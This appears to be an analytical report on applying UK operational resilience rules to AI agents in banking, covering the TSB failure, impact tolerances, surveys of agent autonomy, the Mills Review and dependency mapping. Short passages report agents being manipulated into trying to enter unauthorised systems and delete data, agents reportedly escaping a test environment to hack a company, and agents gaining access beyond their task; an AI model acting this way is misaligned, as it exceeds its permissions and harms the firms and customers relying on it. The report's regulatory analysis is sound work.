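# Operational resilience regulation as a template for governing AI agents in finance

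## Operational resilience rules and the spread of AI agents in finance

Operational resilience is the ability of a firm, or the financial system, to keep delivering services through disruption and to recover from it. A bank with plenty of capital can still cut customers off from their money for a week because a computer system has failed. Since March 2022, the United Kingdom has had rules aimed at such failures. Banks, insurers and payment companies must identify the services that matter most to people outside the firm, decide how much disruption to each is tolerable, and show by testing that they can stay within that limit.

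Regulators wrote the operational resilience rules before AI agents reached the financial industry. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by choosing its own steps and acting through tools, such as payment or customer systems. UK regulators rely on the resilience and outsourcing rules to govern agents and have not written a separate rulebook for AI. Whether rules designed around outages can govern software that makes choices depends a good deal on the rules' details.

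Three authorities supervise the UK financial sector. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which is part of the Bank of England, supervises the soundness of banks and insurers. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) supervises how firms treat customers and markets. Its web page *Our approach to Agentic AI* (November 2026) sets out its expectations for agents. The Bank itself supervises payment systems, clearing houses and other market infrastructure.

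### From preventing failure to assuming it

In July 2018 the three authorities' joint discussion paper, the Bank of England's *Building the UK financial sector's operational resilience* (2018), proposed that firms change their starting point and plan on the basis that disruption will happen. No firm can prevent every risk, and firms often discover that they depend on something only after it breaks. Making every component fully resilient would be impossible, and trying would waste money.

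The authorities also suspected that firms were spending in the wrong order. A firm might first replace its oldest system, the one that crashed most, or whichever one it could afford to replace. But a board can't tell from a system's age, crash record or replacement cost what customers lose when it goes down. So the paper focused on the service and assumed that the systems supporting it would fail. A board that decides in advance how much disruption it can tolerate has to think about what the firm would do during a disruption, as well as how to make one less likely.

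TSB, a British retail bank, had just provided an example. Over the weekend of 20–22 April 2018, it moved most of its customer data and services from the computer platform of Lloyds, its former parent, to a new one. SABIS, the technology arm of TSB's Spanish owner Sabadell, built the new platform and was to run it. The data arrived safely, but the platform did not work properly. According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2022), online and mobile banking failed, so customers telephoned instead and overwhelmed the phone lines, and then they queued in branches whose own systems were running slowly.

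The trouble reached every branch and a significant proportion of TSB's 5.2 million customers, according to the Bank of England. TSB did not return to normal until 10 December, seven and a half months later. By the following April it had received 225,492 complaints and paid £32.7 million in redress. In December 2022 the FCA fined TSB £29.75 million and the PRA fined it £18.9 million. The combined £48.65 million would have been £69.5 million without a discount for settling. The PRA later fined TSB's former chief information officer £81,620 for failing to take reasonable steps to ensure that the bank supervised its supplier properly, the Bank of England announced.

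TSB had prepared for "bumps in the road", as the FCA records, and had rehearsed serious incidents. But the rehearsals assumed that staff would resolve any incident within a few days, and the incident playbooks covered only the first 48 hours. TSB told the regulators that it would not have gone ahead had it thought an incident on this scale might occur. It had relied on a judgement that such an incident was unlikely instead of planning for it, which is roughly the habit that the 2018 paper set out to change. TSB also could not reverse its move off the Lloyds platform.

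Prevention had also failed, through fairly ordinary mistakes. The new platform ran on two data centres, each meant to back up the other. The PRA's *Final Notice* (2022) records that, a few weeks before the move, TSB's technology staff accepted a proposal from SABIS to test only one of them. The staff did not regard this as a risk, so they did not tell the board. Errors in how the two centres worked together later broke customers' sessions in the mobile app and on the website. TSB also relied on a letter in which SABIS said it was ready, although parts of the letter described work that SABIS still intended to do.

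*Banks asked how prepared they are for TSB-style meltdown* (French, 2018) reported that the regulators' discussion paper was not a direct result of TSB's failure, though the discussion paper does mention it, along with a disruption to Visa's payment system the same year. The regulators fined TSB under older requirements on risk management and outsourcing, and the PRA maintains that its 2021 framework largely consolidates duties that firms already had. The framework was new in requiring the tolerable level of harm to be settled before systems were examined.

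### What the UK rules require

Both regulators published their final policies on 29 March 2021. The PRA's supervisory statement, *SS1/21 Operational resilience* (2021), explains how the PRA expects firms to meet the binding rules in its rulebook. *PS21/3 Building operational resilience* (2021) contains the FCA's rules and guidance and covers more kinds of firm, including payment and electronic money companies and investment exchanges.

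The rules came into force on 31 March 2022. By then, firms had to have named their services, set their limits, and done enough mapping and testing to support those choices. They had to be able to stay within the limits by 31 March 2025 at the latest.

A firm starts by identifying its important business services, which are services to outside users whose disruption could cause intolerable harm to customers or threaten the firm's soundness, markets or financial stability. The PRA expects a relatively short list. Payroll does not belong on it because its users are inside the firm, and "mortgages" is too broad because it covers a collection of services. Internal work is still covered when an important business service depends on it. If a bank cannot execute a trade until its risk department has approved it, the approval process is part of the trading service and must also be resilient.

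For each service, the firm then sets an impact tolerance, which is the maximum disruption it judges tolerable, expressed at least as a length of time. It must ignore the cause and likelihood of the disruption. The PRA gives the example of a firm that holds securities for small and medium-sized asset managers. The firm judges that after six hours of disruption its customers cannot settle their trades and consumers may suffer, and that after eight hours the damage to its reputation threatens the firm itself. The six-hour limit matters to the FCA and the eight-hour limit to the PRA. The firm may concentrate on meeting the shorter limit if it can show that doing so also satisfies the longer one.

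The firm next maps the people, processes, technology, facilities, information and suppliers that the service depends on. It then tests itself against severe but plausible scenarios, meaning serious disruptions that are realistic enough to plan for. The tests cover response and recovery, since the tolerance already assumes that prevention has failed. The PRA wants firms to include some scenarios in which they expect to exceed their tolerances, because a board should know where its plans would fail.

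If the map or a test exposes a weakness, the firm has to fix it on a timetable. Reliance on a supplier is no excuse, and the PRA is unlikely to accept a complicated business model as one. It concedes that "rapid technological change" may leave a firm outside its tolerance for a while, since resilience takes time to build. A bank that chose to hand work to agents would probably not persuade the PRA with that argument, but the wording leaves some room for it.

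Finally, the firm writes a self-assessment. It lists the services and tolerances with the reasons for each, describes the mapping and the tests, and states which scenarios the firm could not withstand and what it is doing about its weaknesses. The board must approve the services, the tolerances and the self-assessment, and review them regularly. Firms also have to revisit their list of services and their maps at least once a year, or sooner after a significant change. None of these steps is tied to a particular technology, so supervisors can apply them to an AI agent as readily as to a data centre.

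The 2018 paper noted that no international framework for operational resilience existed. Several authorities have since issued guidance or rules. The US federal banking agencies published a paper of sound practices for the largest banks in October 2020, drawing together existing rules and guidance. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets global standards for banks, issued its *Principles for Operational Resilience* in March 2021. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied to financial firms since January 2025, is binding law that focuses on information technology and its suppliers. Australia's prudential standard CPS 230, in force since July 2025, is close to the British model in requiring firms to identify their critical operations and set tolerance levels for disruption to them.

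### What an AI agent does

When a customer tells her bank that she does not recognise a £60 card payment, a simple chatbot can explain how to dispute it. Conventional software can lead her through a form with every branch programmed in advance. An agent receives the goal of settling the dispute and a set of tools for looking up transactions, searching for the merchant, writing to the customer, blocking the card, opening a claim and crediting a refund.

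The agent then works in a loop. An AI model picks a step, the bank's software carries it out, and the result goes back to the model, which picks the next step. This continues until the agent closes the case or passes it to a member of staff. If the search shows that the merchant trades under a second name and that the customer has paid it every month for two years, the agent may leave the card alone and write to ask whether she wants to cancel a subscription, even though nobody at the bank scripted those steps.

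The model often comes from another company, the model provider. If the provider has an outage, the agent stops, and the bank needs a fallback, meaning another way to deliver the service, using people, simpler software or another model. If the bank wants to leave the provider altogether, it needs an exit plan for doing so without disrupting the service. If so many firms use one supplier that its failure could threaten the UK financial system, the authorities can oversee that supplier directly as a critical third party.

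Banks already know these problems from cloud computing. They have less experience of silent degradation, in which a system keeps responding on time but its answers or actions get worse. For example, after a model update the agent might start rejecting one valid claim in ten, while still replying within seconds. TSB's customers noticed its failure almost at once, but the rejected claimants might not discover this one for months. It also wouldn't count against a tolerance measured only in hours of downtime.

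### How much autonomy firms give their agents

The most detailed UK evidence comes from a survey that the two authorities published on 26 October 2026, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), the fourth in a series. In total, 196 firms responded, including banks, insurers and investment firms. The figures on autonomy come only from the 105 firms that completed the full version, which contained the detailed questions about agents. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that 80% of those 105 firms had deployed agents and another 14% planned to do so within twelve months.

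The survey sorted agents by how much they may do without a person. The third column illustrates each level with the disputed card payment.

| Level of autonomy | What the agent may do | In the disputed payment | Share of firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision support | Recommend; a person decides | Drafts a finding for a member of staff | 80% |
| Constrained execution | Act within predefined rules | Refunds small sums that meet set conditions | 46% |
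| Conditional autonomy | Act, with human approval for certain actions | Handles the case but asks before any refund | 22% |
| Broad autonomy | Start and carry out actions with limited real-time human involvement | Spots the odd payment, blocks the card and refunds the customer | 2% |

Firms could report more than one level, so the shares add up to well over 100%. Since 80% of firms have agents and 80% have agents that recommend, practically every firm using agents has some that only advise. The 2% share represents about two of the 105 firms.

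Firms mostly use agents for office productivity and writing code, and less often to deal with customers. In December 2025, the FCA's chief data officer, Jessica Rusu, expected early consumer-facing uses to arrive "in earnest" in early 2026, according to The Star's *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator* (2025). By October 2026, 16% of the firms in the full survey used agents for automated communication with customers, and 34% either did so or planned to.

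The numbers are even smaller for the most sensitive work. No more than 9% were using agents, or expected to within the coming year, to execute trades, initiate payments or approve outcomes for customers. Large trading firms elsewhere seem equally cautious. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported that JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades by itself (*AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权*, 2026).

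These figures are self-reported and come from a small sample. The regulators present them as evidence about the firms that took part, and warn against comparing them directly with earlier editions, whose respondents and scope differed. With that caveat, 86% of firms were using some form of AI, compared with 75% in the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) and 58% two years before that.

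Other surveys of agents report quite different results. The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit, found that 62% of financial firms had deployed agents and that 93% of those gave them autonomy, CIO Dive reports. A global survey summarised in Burges Salmon's *An eye on AI in financial services* put only about 21% of firms beyond the pilot stage. Some of the gap must come from who answered, but much of it probably comes from differences in what the terms cover. "Autonomy" might mean issuing a refund under a fixed rule or running a case from start to finish, and "deployed" might mean a coding assistant on a few desks. The UK survey separates levels of autonomy, so its 2% is more informative than a single figure for "autonomous" agents would be.

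Even so, 2% is a poor measure of how exposed important business services are. A service can still become unable to run without an agent that only makes recommendations, if the staff who used to do the analysis have moved on. Coding agents, among the most common kind, help write the software that services run on, and faults in configuration, capacity and code locked TSB's customers out of their accounts. Outside suppliers provide 53% of the AI systems that firms rate as highly material. In the full survey, 94% of firms had firm-wide policies, principles or standards for AI, but DIGIT notes that only around half reported ongoing monitoring, the control most likely to detect an agent whose answers are getting worse while it still responds promptly.

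## What supervisors have said about AI agents

UK authorities have published a lot about AI since 2022, but most of the binding parts predate AI agents. A regulator can fine a firm for breaking a rule, and a firm that departs from a PRA supervisory statement should expect questions. Letters, joint statements and reviews create no duties, but they show what supervisors will probably ask about. A firm that ignored a published warning would struggle to argue that it had behaved reasonably.

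### How AI came under the resilience rules

In 2022 the Bank of England and the FCA published a joint discussion paper on how their existing rules applied to AI, and asked how those rules might need to change. Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, recalls in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (2026) that many respondents saw no regulatory barrier to adopting AI safely. They were more concerned about relying on other companies' models and data.

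The FCA similarly does not plan to introduce "extra regulations" for AI. In 2024 it explained how its rules apply to the technology. It prefers broad principles to detailed rules because AI changes quickly.

In April 2025 the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, which looks for threats to the financial system as a whole, named four areas to watch: AI in the core decisions of banks and insurers, AI in financial markets, operational risk at AI suppliers, and the changing threat of cyber-attack. The resilience rules already covered supplier failures and cyber-attacks, which is probably a large part of why supervisors turned to them. The rules fit less well when a bank makes bad loans because its model misjudges borrowers, since the lending service never goes down.

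The FCA's *Rethinking regulation for the age of AI* gives another reason why firms must map and govern their dependence on model providers. Technology and cyber problems accounted for 98% of the operational incidents firms reported to the FCA in the previous year.

Some of the practical detail has come from the Cross Market Operational Resilience Group, in which the authorities and the industry work together. Its AI taskforce collected existing guidance in May 2025. It later published a model for dividing security responsibilities between AI suppliers and financial firms, and two severe but plausible scenarios for firms to use in tests. Both scenarios involve attackers who use AI, so neither covers what happens when a bank's own agent goes wrong.

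### The Treasury Committee and the Bank's reply

In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee, which scrutinises the Treasury and the financial regulators, criticised the authorities for a "wait and see" approach to AI. The committee, which can recommend measures but not impose them, called on the Bank of England and the FCA to run AI-specific stress tests so that firms would be ready for a market shock driven by AI. It also wanted the Treasury to designate the major AI and cloud providers as critical third parties by the end of the year.

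Breeden replied on 1 April 2026 and rejected the criticism. She pointed to the 2022 discussion paper, guidance on model risk, the regular survey of firms, and roundtables with banks and insurers. The PRA had also made AI one of its supervisory priorities for 2026. She defended technology-neutral rules as flexible and effective, and noted that the industry had welcomed them. She agreed that stress tests were valuable but did not promise a separate AI exercise for firms. The Bank was running its own scenario analysis and working to add AI scenarios to cyber and operational tests.

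The work Breeden listed is good evidence that the Bank has not been inactive, but it is a weaker answer to the charge that the Bank is waiting. Most of it helps the Bank find out what firms are doing, and little of it guides firms on what to do about agents. The industry's approval doesn't prove much either, because firms rarely ask for more rules.

She made a better argument about timing, writing that firms had not yet adopted generative or agentic AI in a way that threatened the financial system, although the risk could grow quickly. The survey published that October is consistent with this, since only 2% of firms reported agents with broad autonomy.

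### The joint statement on frontier AI

On 15 May 2026 the FCA, the Bank and the Treasury issued a joint statement on frontier AI, meaning the most capable models available. They warned that these models already outperform skilled practitioners in cyber security, and work faster, at lower cost and on a larger scale. They said firms needed to prepare "in line with our operational resilience rules and expectations", and that boards should understand the threat and staff should be able to fix many more vulnerabilities at once. Firms also had to limit access to their systems, manage risks from suppliers and open-source software, and be able to recover quickly from an attack.

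The authorities added in a footnote that they did not intend the statement to introduce new expectations. Baker McKenzie (2026), a law firm, still advised firms to read it against the FCA's existing requirements on governance, resilience and risk management. Ropes & Gray (2026), another law firm, noted that the statement gives supervisors a structured way to assess how well firms have prepared. A duty to keep systems secure becomes harder to meet as attackers improve, even if its wording stays the same.

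The statement is about attackers' use of AI and bears only indirectly on firms' own agents. The authorities suggested that firms consider AI-enabled defences that can work at the speed of an AI-driven attack, and automate repairs where appropriate. But software with enough access to repair a bank's payment servers also has enough access to take them down. The authorities addressed this only briefly, telling firms to mitigate the operational risks of fixing vulnerabilities faster.

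Regulation Tomorrow (2026) reports that in September 2026 the FCA published observations from firms on the same subject, again without new rules or expectations. AI models worked best in cyber security when firms gave them context, including which systems support which important business services. The maps firms drew for the resilience rules could supply some of that context.

### The Mills Review

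The FCA's board asked Sheldon Mills to examine how AI could change retail financial services by 2030 and beyond. *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), published in July, draws on 140 written submissions and on discussions with firms, academics, consumer groups and regulators. Its findings are not binding, and the FCA's board and executive will decide what to do with them.

Mills describes autonomy by the role left to the human:

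- An operator uses AI as a tool, for instance to summarise the terms of a product.
- A collaborator plans and works with the AI, perhaps refining a comparison of savings accounts.
- A consultant gives guidance while the AI takes the lead. The AI might draw up a plan for switching accounts and ask about preferences, but the person decides.
- An approver authorises the key steps of something that the AI has prepared, such as a transfer.
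- An observer sets boundaries in advance and monitors the results while the AI acts.

These levels don't exactly match those in the October survey. Suppose a bank's agent refunds small sums under fixed conditions without asking anyone. In the survey, this would count as constrained execution, which 46% of firms reported and which is two levels below broad autonomy. On Mills's scale, the bank's staff would already be observers. The difficulties he expects at the top of his scale may therefore arise sooner than the survey's 2% figure suggests, at least for simple tasks.

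Mills then judges how well five parts of the regulatory framework cope at each level. The table shortens his labels.

| Regime | Operator | Collaborator | Consultant | Approver | Observer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operational resilience | More complex | More complex | More complex | Under pressure | Possible system-level failure |
| Senior managers regime | Effective | Effective | Effective | More complex | Under pressure |
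| Consumer Duty | Effective | Effective | Effective | More complex | Under pressure |
| Regulatory perimeter (which activities need authorisation) | Effective | More complex | Pressure emerging | Under pressure | Possible mismatch |
| Boundary between regulated advice and guidance | Effective | Effective | More complex | Under pressure | Possible regulatory arbitrage |

Operational resilience is the only regime that Mills does not rate as effective at the operator level. His reason is that firms depend on the same few suppliers, which can happen even when the AI has very little autonomy. For example, if claims handlers at thirty insurers use one provider's model only to summarise files, people still make every decision, but a single outage slows all thirty insurers at once.

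At the operator level, Mills thinks each firm's controls still work. Once many firms use the same models for similar recommendations, their mistakes may coincide, and a single firm may not be able to do enough about it. When people only approve or observe, he expects common points of failure, and eventually disruption that spreads too fast for authorities to easily coordinate a response.

The senior managers regime remains workable for longer because it depends on human control. Named executives must take reasonable steps to prevent breaches in the areas they run, a test that TSB's former chief information officer failed. While people make the decisions, an executive can show what those people did and how the firm supervised them. An executive would find it much harder to show meaningful control over an agent that acts continuously, particularly if its model has changed since the firm tested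 it.

Similar reasoning applies to the Consumer Duty, which requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. A firm can usually show what a customer understood about one decision, but this will be harder when the customer consents once and an AI system then makes thousands of small decisions for her. Mills warns that the customer may be harmed before she knows about it.

Putting resilience on an autonomy scale is slightly misleading. A firm could run a very autonomous agent on its own small model and add nothing to the industry's dependence on a few suppliers, while a bank whose staff all use one popular chatbot would add quite a lot. The resilience ratings also leave out the problem of an agent that stays online but acts wrongly, which autonomy can make worse inside a single firm. Mills discusses models that become less reliable over time, but mainly as a matter for monitoring,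 model governance and senior managers. On resilience, he notes that firms can already map their AI dependencies, set impact tolerances, arrange contingencies and run tests. He concludes that the existing regimes work as designed and that the new risks lie between firms.

None of his seven recommendations would rewrite the resilience rules. To deal with shared suppliers, he wants the authorities to consider an agreed plan for AI failures that hit many firms at once. The plan could set out who does what and when to escalate, and the authorities could rehearse it with other countries.

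For more autonomous systems, Mills recommends that the FCA track how far firms have moved along his scale and clarify how the senior managers regime and the Consumer Duty apply. He also wants firms to be able to show that they remain in control of a running system, by continuing to test it after launch and having controls that detect when it moves outside its expected bounds. These measures would do more than anything else in the review to catch silent degradation, but Mills puts them under governance and accountability and does not connect them to an impact tolerance.

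He recommends that the FCA build its own capability to assess AI models, so that it does not have to rely on what firms and suppliers tell it. He also recommends that the FCA use AI to look for patterns across firms, with human supervisors deciding when to intervene. The other recommendations mostly concern consumers. They include a review, within three to six months, of the general-purpose chatbots that people use for financial decisions.

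Mills thinks some frameworks will need to change if firms move beyond the approver level towards full autonomy. But he does not want anyone to "rush to write rules", and he words nearly every recommendation as something the FCA "should consider".

### The FCA's expectations of November 2026

Four months after the review, the FCA published its page on agents. *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (Albu, 2026) reports that a firm and its senior managers remain responsible for compliance whether they build an AI system or buy it. Firms should be able to show that they understand how much autonomy a system has, what risks it creates, and which controls those risks require, in real time and under stress. Where agents move money, arrange borrowing or make investments, firms must consider the operational resilience of their own platforms and those of their commercial partners.

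The FCA also wants firms to prepare to deal with customers' own AI agents. According to Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026), the regulator plans an "Agentic Policy Sprint" to bring together firms, technology providers and policymakers.

The FCA is explaining firms' existing duties, so the page is not a rulebook for agents. But a supervisor can now ask a bank to state how autonomous an agent is and show that its controls suit that level, which is much more specific than asking whether the bank has an AI policy.

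Firms may want more detail. Earlier in November the FCA published findings on good practice in the use of AI, but David Rundle, a partner at the law firm BCLP, complained that they gave little indication of what the regulator expects (*BCLP lawyer David Rundle*, Investment Week, 2026). By the end of the month the FCA had also outlined good and poor practice for AI agents and called for clear limits on them to protect consumers (O'Hanlon, *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI*, 2026).

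### Positions outside the UK

The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial authorities internationally, has been more explicit about human control of agents. Andrew Bailey, the Bank of England's governor, chairs it. The FSB's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a consultation that opened on 10 June, offered firms a "menu" of 12 practices. Larger firms and those using AI in critical functions might need to apply them more strictly. The FSB did not intend to set an international standard. It did not design the practices for the risks of frontier models, although some would help, as the law firm Orrick (2026) pointed out.

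The final version followed on 15 October and is also voluntary. DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) lists four practices on firm-wide governance and eight on managing AI from selection to use. Several overlap with operational resilience, such as monitoring performance, testing for cyber threats, and planning for business continuity when firms rely on outside AI providers.

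One of the FSB's case studies shows why it was worried about agents. While testing its agents before putting them into service, a large life insurer found that people could manipulate them into trying to enter systems the agents had no authority to use. One agent tried to delete data files. Because the insurer found this before deployment, the case is better evidence of the value of testing than of how often such things happen.

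The FSB made its advice on agents stricter after the consultation. It says firms should set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek human approval, and should supervise higher-risk uses more closely, according to The Express Tribune's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026). The FSB cited feedback on the draft, growing interest from firms, and the distinct risks of agents. Policymakers had also become more worried after a series of incidents, including one in July in which OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face.

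The FSB also dropped a recommendation that firms treat AI as "synthetic employees". It now warns that agents "do not reason like humans" and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways. This matters for resilience because a bank relies on its staff to notice when an instruction makes no sense. If one employee misreads a refund policy, colleagues may well notice, but an agent could apply the same misreading to every refund that day.

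In November 2025 the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, proposed guidelines on AI risk management that expressly cover agents. MAS guidelines are not law, but MAS can consider a firm's compliance with them when assessing its risk. This makes them similar in status to a PRA supervisory statement.

Australia's CPS 230 is binding and does not name specific technologies, so a bank that uses agents to process payments has to keep disruptions to payments within its tolerance, just as it would with older software. The US agencies' paper on sound practices for the largest banks is not binding, and it dates from 2020, before agents of this kind existed.

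Two binding EU laws, DORA and the AI Act, may apply to the same agent. The AI Act imposes duties based on a system's purpose, with heavier ones for uses such as assessing a person's creditworthiness. The Star reported in December 2025 that the AI Act had created uncertainty about how the EU would treat agents in finance. British banks were ahead of their European rivals in trying out customer-facing agents, which the newspaper attributed partly to the FCA's testing schemes.

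### Technology-neutral or agent-specific rules

One argument for technology-neutral rules is that a customer who cannot reach her money for six hours suffers the same harm whether the cause is an agent or a burst water pipe. Another is that a rule about agents would need to define them. Mills notes that companies increasingly apply "agentic" to older workflows that follow fixed rules and have little real autonomy. Firms could escape an agent-specific rule, or fall under it by accident, because of how they label a product.

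AI models change faster than financial rules do, which is another reason for caution. The resilience framework took almost four years to go from a discussion paper to rules in force. More than 20 frontier models came out during Mills's review, which took well under a year. UK Finance (2025), the trade body for banks, argued that premature rules or guidance could slow the development of useful agents. It has an obvious interest in saying so, but detailed rules written in 2024 would probably fit today's agents badly.

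But general rules leave every firm to work out the same details alone, and that vagueness can also hold back adoption. TheCityUK, which represents the wider financial industry, reported that its members wanted targeted clarification of how existing frameworks apply to particular uses of AI. Respondents told Mills that clearer guidance on the "reasonable steps" expected of senior managers would make them more confident about adopting autonomous systems.

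General rules may also miss what is unusual about agents. A firm can follow every step of the UK resilience rules without deciding when an agent must stop and ask a person, a decision that the FSB's approval triggers would require. The October survey offers some support for this worry, since far more firms had AI policies than reported ongoing monitoring. Writing a policy is easier than monitoring an agent, and firms can be tempted to stop at the policy when the rules set only a general expectation of good governance.

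The two camps disagree less than they seem to. UK Finance accepted that supervisors might set expectations for agents if these were "targeted to specific points of genuine uncertainty". The FSB has shown that an authority can refer to agents explicitly and recommend approval triggers without writing a binding rule. It seems better to keep the rules neutral and add guidance on a few points of uncertainty, since a regulator can revise guidance much faster than rules.

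However, guidance can only explain an existing duty. The resilience rules plainly cover a bank that loses its disputes service because a model provider has an outage. If the bank measures its tolerance only in hours of downtime, guidance on those rules will do little about silent degradation.

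## Mapping agents to the services they support

To judge how long it could manage without an agent, a bank has to know which services use the agent and what the agent needs to work. The maps that the resilience rules require should show both.

### What a map must contain

The PRA's binding text requires a firm only to identify and document the resources, from staff to data centres, that each important business service needs. The FCA's binding text, *SYSC 15A.4 Mapping*, covers the same resources but also requires the record to be good enough for the firm to find vulnerabilities and fix them.

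Neither regulator prescribes a format. The PRA expects each firm to develop its own method, with as much detail as it needs to find weak points and design tests. The firm must also explain in its self-assessment how it captured the relationships between resources, so an inventory of systems isn't enough. For example, a bank that lists its ledger and its fraud screening also has to record that payments stop when the screening stops, because it will need that information in a disruption.

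A firm can start by listing the activities that make up a service, from taking on an obligation to a customer to fulfilling it, and identifying those without which the service fails. It then lists the resources each of these activities depends on and works out what would happen if the firm lost them. Software can do part of this. CloudStratex's *FCA Regulated Firms and Service Mapping*, a vendor's page, describes using the ServiceNow platform to discover technology services and then label them with the business services they support. Such tools are probably better at finding servers than at identifying when only one employee knows how to restart them.

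The map also includes suppliers' resources. The FCA expects a firm to understand the people, processes and technology behind a supplier's service well enough to meet its own mapping duty. The PRA lets firms ask suppliers for their own maps, but does not insist on it where other assurance works better. It also expects firms to understand how far they rely on their suppliers' subcontractors. For an agent, these could include the cloud company that runs the model provider's computers.

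### How agents complicate the map

An agent chooses its tools and data while it runs, so engineers can't identify its dependencies from the code the way they usually can with conventional software. An agent that handles disputed card payments might search for the merchant in one case and not in the next. A team that watched it for a week would record the common tools but could easily miss one that the agent needs in one case out of five hundred.

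A bank can map much of what an agent depends on by listing every tool and data source connected to it, then using logs to see how often the agent calls each one. This doesn't work if the agent can browse the web or write and run its own code, because nobody can list in advance everything it might use. The bank then has to map the networks and accounts that the agent can reach.

Maps of agents go out of date quickly, so the yearly review may come too late. The FCA requires an earlier review after a material change to the firm's business, its important services or its impact tolerances, but a developer can connect a new tool to an agent in an afternoon without obviously changing any of these. The firm still has a general duty to keep the map under review, but if it waited for one of the listed changes, it could work from an outdated map for months. It would be safer to require someone to update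 the agent's entry before any new tool or model version is released.

One agent may also support several services. Suppose a bank uses the same agent to look up customer records for disputes, loans and complaints. Each service's map will list the agent, but the bank will notice the overlap only if someone compares the maps. When a firm sets a tolerance, the PRA expects it to consider the failure of related services, including those that share resources. To do that for agents, staff need to be able to search the maps both by service and by agent.

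There are also overlaps among the suppliers. DFSA's *Frontier and agentic AI*, a research paper from Dubai's financial regulator and a Cambridge initiative on digital regulation, warns that a varied set of direct suppliers can hide reliance on the same models, infrastructure and identity services. According to DIGIT, three companies accounted for 79% of the cloud and computing relationships that UK firms reported in the October survey.

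Some agents are missing from the map because the bank did not knowingly install them. Jonathan Shelby, of Oxford University's computer science department, argues in *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026) that AI often enters a firm below the level at which the firm catalogues its services. A vendor builds it into a product, or a project team adds it to a workflow, and nobody records it in the resilience register. The map may still list a "case management system" long after that system has begun closing cases by itself.

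The October survey suggests that this is a real problem. DIGIT reports that outside suppliers provided 53% of the AI systems that firms rated as highly material, up from 35% in 2024, although the two surveys covered different firms. According to 凤凰网, only 24% of firms said they understood third-party systems in depth, and 81% relied mainly on suppliers' assurances. A firm might understand a system well enough to map it without understanding it in depth, so the 24% is not a compliance rate. But a bank can't tell from a supplier's safety assurance which model a product calls or what happens when that model is unavailable.

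DORA requires EU firms to keep an inventory of technology assets as well as a record of what their important functions depend on. An agent that no important service needs could therefore still appear in a firm's records.

### What an agent is meant, allowed and able to do

An agent's permissions can extend well beyond its task. According to Policy Authority's *AI Agent Governance*, the FCA noted in its November 2026 guidance that agents without strict access controls had gained access to sensitive systems and data, even while pursuing legitimate aims.

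Suppose the disputes agent is meant to settle disputed card payments. Its instructions allow it to refund up to £100 without asking anyone. But the bank set it up with a copy of a staff login, so it can credit any account with any amount.

The DFSA paper separates intended outcomes from permitted actions, and a firm needs to control both. An agent that pays the same fraudster £90 sixty times can stay within its limit on every payment and still produce a result nobody intended. The paper also analyses the deployed system rather than the model alone, because the harm an agent can do depends on its access, its authority and the critical operations it can affect. A model that is harmless in a tool for summarising letters could be dangerous if given a login to the ledger.

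As worded, the UK rules require the map to record the resources a service needs, including whatever an agent uses to perform its intended task. The rules don't mention an agent's permissions, and a firm could read them as not requiring the map to include those permissions.

Reading the requirement to cover only the resources a service needs would leave a large gap, because an agent can disrupt a service that does not need it. Mortgage payments can run without the disputes agent, so their map would omit it. Yet if the agent can write to a ledger that both disputes and mortgage payments use, it can disrupt those payments. The FCA requires a map good enough to reveal vulnerabilities, so the better reading is that it must also record what the agent can do, at least where the agent could alter something an important business service depends on. Limiting the entries to that kind of access would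 keep the work manageable for a bank with hundreds of agents.

The agent's permitted actions are mainly a matter for the bank's controls, but it is useful to list them beside the map. If the agent can do more than the bank allows, the bank has found a vulnerability, which it can usually fix by narrowing the access the agent's login gives. A limit that exists only in the agent's written instructions should not count as a restriction on what it can do, because the agent may misread the instructions or an attacker may persuade it to ignore them.

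### Shelby's matrix

Once an agent is on the map, the firm has to decide how much attention to give it. Shelby points out that an AI system can be accurate, fair, well documented and properly overseen, and still leave the firm with no way to run a service if the system fails. He thinks firms often miss this because the people who assess AI models and the people responsible for resilience rarely share a register, though he gives no figures for how common that is.

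His method sorts each AI dependency in two ways. Criticality, which he treats as simply high or low, measures how much the component contributes to an important business service and how badly its failure would eat into the impact tolerance. Substitutability measures how easily the firm could deliver the service without the component, and has three classes:

- A **substitutable** component is one that the firm could replace with another model or provider within acceptable effort and time.
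- With a **degradable** component, the service could revert within its impact tolerance to a reduced or non-AI method, such as manual work or fixed rules.
- An **irreducible** component has no workable fallback, so the service fails with it.

Combining the two gives four tiers.

| Tier | Criticality | Class | What the firm should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | High | Irreducible | Get assurance about the provider's resilience, plan for exit and continuity, inform the board, check for overreliance on one provider, and work to make the component replaceable |
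| 2 | High | Degradable or substitutable | Set a tolerance for running with the component impaired or absent, and regularly rehearse the switch |
| 3 | Low | Irreducible | Contain and monitor it, and watch for it spreading into critical services |
| 4 | Low | Substitutable | Apply ordinary monitoring and change control |

The tiers leave out components that are degradable and of low criticality. The light treatment in Tier 4 would probably do for them.

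One of Shelby's illustrative cases is a large language model assistant that answers customers' first queries. Its criticality is high because customers depend on it directly. But the firm's contact centre still has enough staff to take over, so the assistant is degradable and belongs in Tier 2. The firm should make sure the centre can absorb the work, and practise handing it over. Managers may see that the centre is underused and cut it, which would move the assistant towards Tier 1 even though the AI had not changed.

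In another case, a firm replaces the fixed rules that monitor its payments with a machine-learning model. If it has kept neither the old rules nor any other method, the model is irreducible and belongs in Tier 1. Shelby suggests the firm might maintain fallback rules and should monitor the model for silent degradation, since a drifting model could let bad payments through or block good ones without any outage. He would extend impact tolerances to cover such errors as well as downtime.

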